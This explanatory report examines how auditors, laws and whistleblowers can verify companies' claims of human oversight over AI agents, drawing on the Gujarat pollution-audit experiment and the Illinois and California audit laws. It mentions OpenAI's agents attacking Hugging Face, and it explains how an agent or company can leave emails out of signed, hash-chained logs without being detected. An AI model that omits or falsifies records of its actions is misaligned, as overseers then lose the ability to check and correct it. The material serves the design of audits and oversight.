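The auditor compares three records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the permissions that people approve, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm. Zhao then describes four emails:

- For one email, all three records agree, so it followed the policy.
- For another, the agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log contains no permission. This one email is enough to disprove the claim about March.
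- For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor can't decide.
- The fourth appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's, although the agent's log is signed and its hash chain is intact. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the email or a person used the same account.

Zhao proves that an auditor who reads only the company's own records can never safely confirm a claim such as "a person approved every email this month." If the company sent an extra email that nobody approved and left it out of the log, the claim would be false, but the records would be identical to those from a month in which a person approved every email. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because leaving out an email doesn't alter any of the entries in the log.

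One well-documented exception can disprove a claim, but confirming the claim requires independent evidence that would reveal any violation. An email gateway can provide this evidence if every email has to pass through it.

The proof assumes that a company may omit entries from its log but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. Real companies can also invent entries, which makes a claim even harder to confirm. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway. This is a reasonable safeguard against a careless team or a misbehaving agent, but it helps much less if senior managers are willing to falsify all three records. An auditor worried about that would want a log kept by another company, such as a cloud provider. Hugging Face's records served this purpose when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

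Zhao invented the emails for teaching, but also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the log an agent's software keeps about itself. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over this log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

Some claims also depend on facts that ordinary logs don't contain. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of whether a person could have stopped an agent. A log may show that the agent made a payment at 10:02 and that a supervisor was on duty. It also needs to show whether the supervisor had the authority to stop the payment and how much time they had. Janssen points out that a record with all the right details can still be false. Zhao adds that even a valid approval doesn't show what the approver understood at the time.

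Hash chains may improve detection only temporarily. Suppose 40% of false records result from later alterations, and inspectors recognise 30% of all false records. If a hash chain exposed every alteration, inspectors would recognise 58%. But companies would soon learn to write the false entry at the start, and the figure would fall back to 30%. A hash chain would still prevent a company from rewriting its log after an accident, when it knows what the inspectors will be looking for.

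### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced outside audits of polluting factories in 1996, after an order from its High Court. Each factory hired a private firm to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the regulator. The rules for auditors looked strict. Their teams needed qualifications in science and engineering, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

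However, the factories chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees ($850). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that auditors often did not take the measurements.

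In 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Other experts repeated the measurements after 20% of the visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the most accurate third of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

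Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. When experts repeated the measurements, only 19% of readings were in that range. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for auditors and 14% for the experts. False reports that a factory was within the limits fell by 80%, according to 3ie, which funded the study.

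The factories in the new system, where auditors reported more truthfully, also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. In the same project, doubling the number of government inspections had no statistically significant effect on pollution.

The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, their pay and the checks on their work all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Higher pay alone might have improved some audits. Pollution is also easier to check than human oversight, because an expert can return to a chimney a week later and measure its emissions again. A second AI auditor could repeat a test of a model's abilities or reread a sample of stored alerts, but couldn't go back and measure whether an employee was paying attention last June.

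### How Illinois and California plan to use outside auditors

Developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own yearly auditors, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. The law bans linking the fee to the result, which removes the crudest form of pressure, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year will still have a reason to be lenient. The law also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit.

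The Illinois General Assembly included some protection against careless audits. The audit report must explain the auditor's methods, describe the information the auditor reviewed and name everyone who took part. The lead auditor must sign it. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. An official who suspects that an auditor was too lenient might have to open an investigation to find out.

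California has chosen voluntary audits. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must also decide how to suspend organizations that lose their independence or misrepresent facts in their audit reports.

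SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations, and those that do may pay for their own assessments, as in Illinois. The main incentive is that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. This may persuade careful companies to buy an audit, but a company with something to hide can decline.

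Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Members of Congress from both parties have released a draft bill that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has told officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

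### Levels of assurance

A company can call itself "audited" after a brief check of its documents or after months of access to its staff and systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines particular AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4.

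An audit at level 1 or 2 may make a false oversight record more likely to be detected, but it can't rule out determined deception. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had this limitation because it relied partly on OpenAI's own answers.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. If an auditor confirms in March that staff can monitor 50 agents, and the company runs 5,000 by June, the March report could mislead anyone who still relies on it. They recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or incidents.

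Their proposal deals with some of the problems seen in Gujarat. They want standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but auditors would need outside supervision too.

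### Employees who report what they saw

An employee may know things that no log contains, for example, that nobody read the alerts or that a manager told reviewers to approve everything. Whistleblowers can therefore prompt an inspection and tell inspectors where to look.

Suppose 20 employees know that a company skipped its oversight, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If inspectors recognise 90% of false records when they have a witness, a sanction of about $31 million would outweigh a saving of $5 million. If only two employees know, the chance of a report falls to about 2% and the necessary sanction rises to about $279 million. A dishonest company therefore has a reason to tell as few people as possible. Real employees also influence one another, so one firing could stop all 20 from reporting.

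Critics and supporters disagree about how well California's SB 53 protects such people. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments limited the law's protections to employees in critical safety roles, and mostly to cases where somebody had already been hurt. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee warning of a future disaster would need "a crystal ball" to know that the damage would be large enough for the law to protect them.

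The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets the law as protecting more employees. SB 53 adds to an older California law that protects any employee who reports their employer to the government with reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law. Because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, any employee who reports one should be protected, whatever their job. The limit to safety roles applies only to reports of dangerous but legal conduct.

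The Institute's reading seems right for false oversight claims, but an employee needs a violation to report. If a company promised only to review alerts "in a timely manner", an employee who sees an alert go unreviewed for nine days has less reason to believe that the company broke the law. Vague wording can therefore weaken both the protection of witnesses and the case against the company.

Both sides agree that excluding contractors is a serious gap, since AI companies often hire them to test models. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the new protections exclude outside auditors. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and require no minimum level of harm.

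The state's fine for punishing a whistleblower is also small, up to $10,000 according to the Institute for Law & AI, although the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Employees of AI companies may have far more than $10,000 at stake in company shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told Congress that departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 53 doesn't mention this kind of threat.

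Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower protections, telling the newspaper that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. These concerns better support controlling where a report goes than limiting who can make one, because a contractor could report confidentially to the Attorney General without revealing a trade secret to the public.

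### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Inspecting AI systems can be expensive. Albergotti (2026) noted in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that reviewers needed $400,000 in computing to examine OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 classes as a large developer, but the same cost would be a much heavier burden for a start-up. The figure also covers only the computing for a single incident.

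Albergotti also argues that laws of this kind go out of date almost immediately. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. A rule requiring an outsider to choose the case, or someone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work, would probably go out of date more slowly than a list of technical tests.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Companies have good reasons to protect their models and security plans, and Illinois lets them stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents. But if the auditor can't keep copies, a second auditor can check the work only with the company's help. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarise it. An AI summary is a new record that somebody has to trust, which was also a problem for the reviewers of OpenAI's transcripts.

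There may also be too few good auditors. In Gujarat, many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports profitably. AI auditors need rare skills that developers also want, and many people with those skills have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between developer and auditor jobs. That would make auditors more independent, but at first it would leave fewer people qualified to do the work.

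Demand for audits could grow faster than the supply of competent auditors, and auditors might then work through a checklist, as those who examined British military safety cases did. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

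Such a body could also measure how good auditors are. Zhao suggests testing an audit method by planting known violations in a set of records and counting how many the method finds. A supervisor could give every AI auditor the same set, with some true records mixed in. If an auditor caught 27 of 30 false records but also condemned 12 of 30 true ones, the supervisor would know that it was too quick to condemn records and not especially good at telling false ones from true ones.
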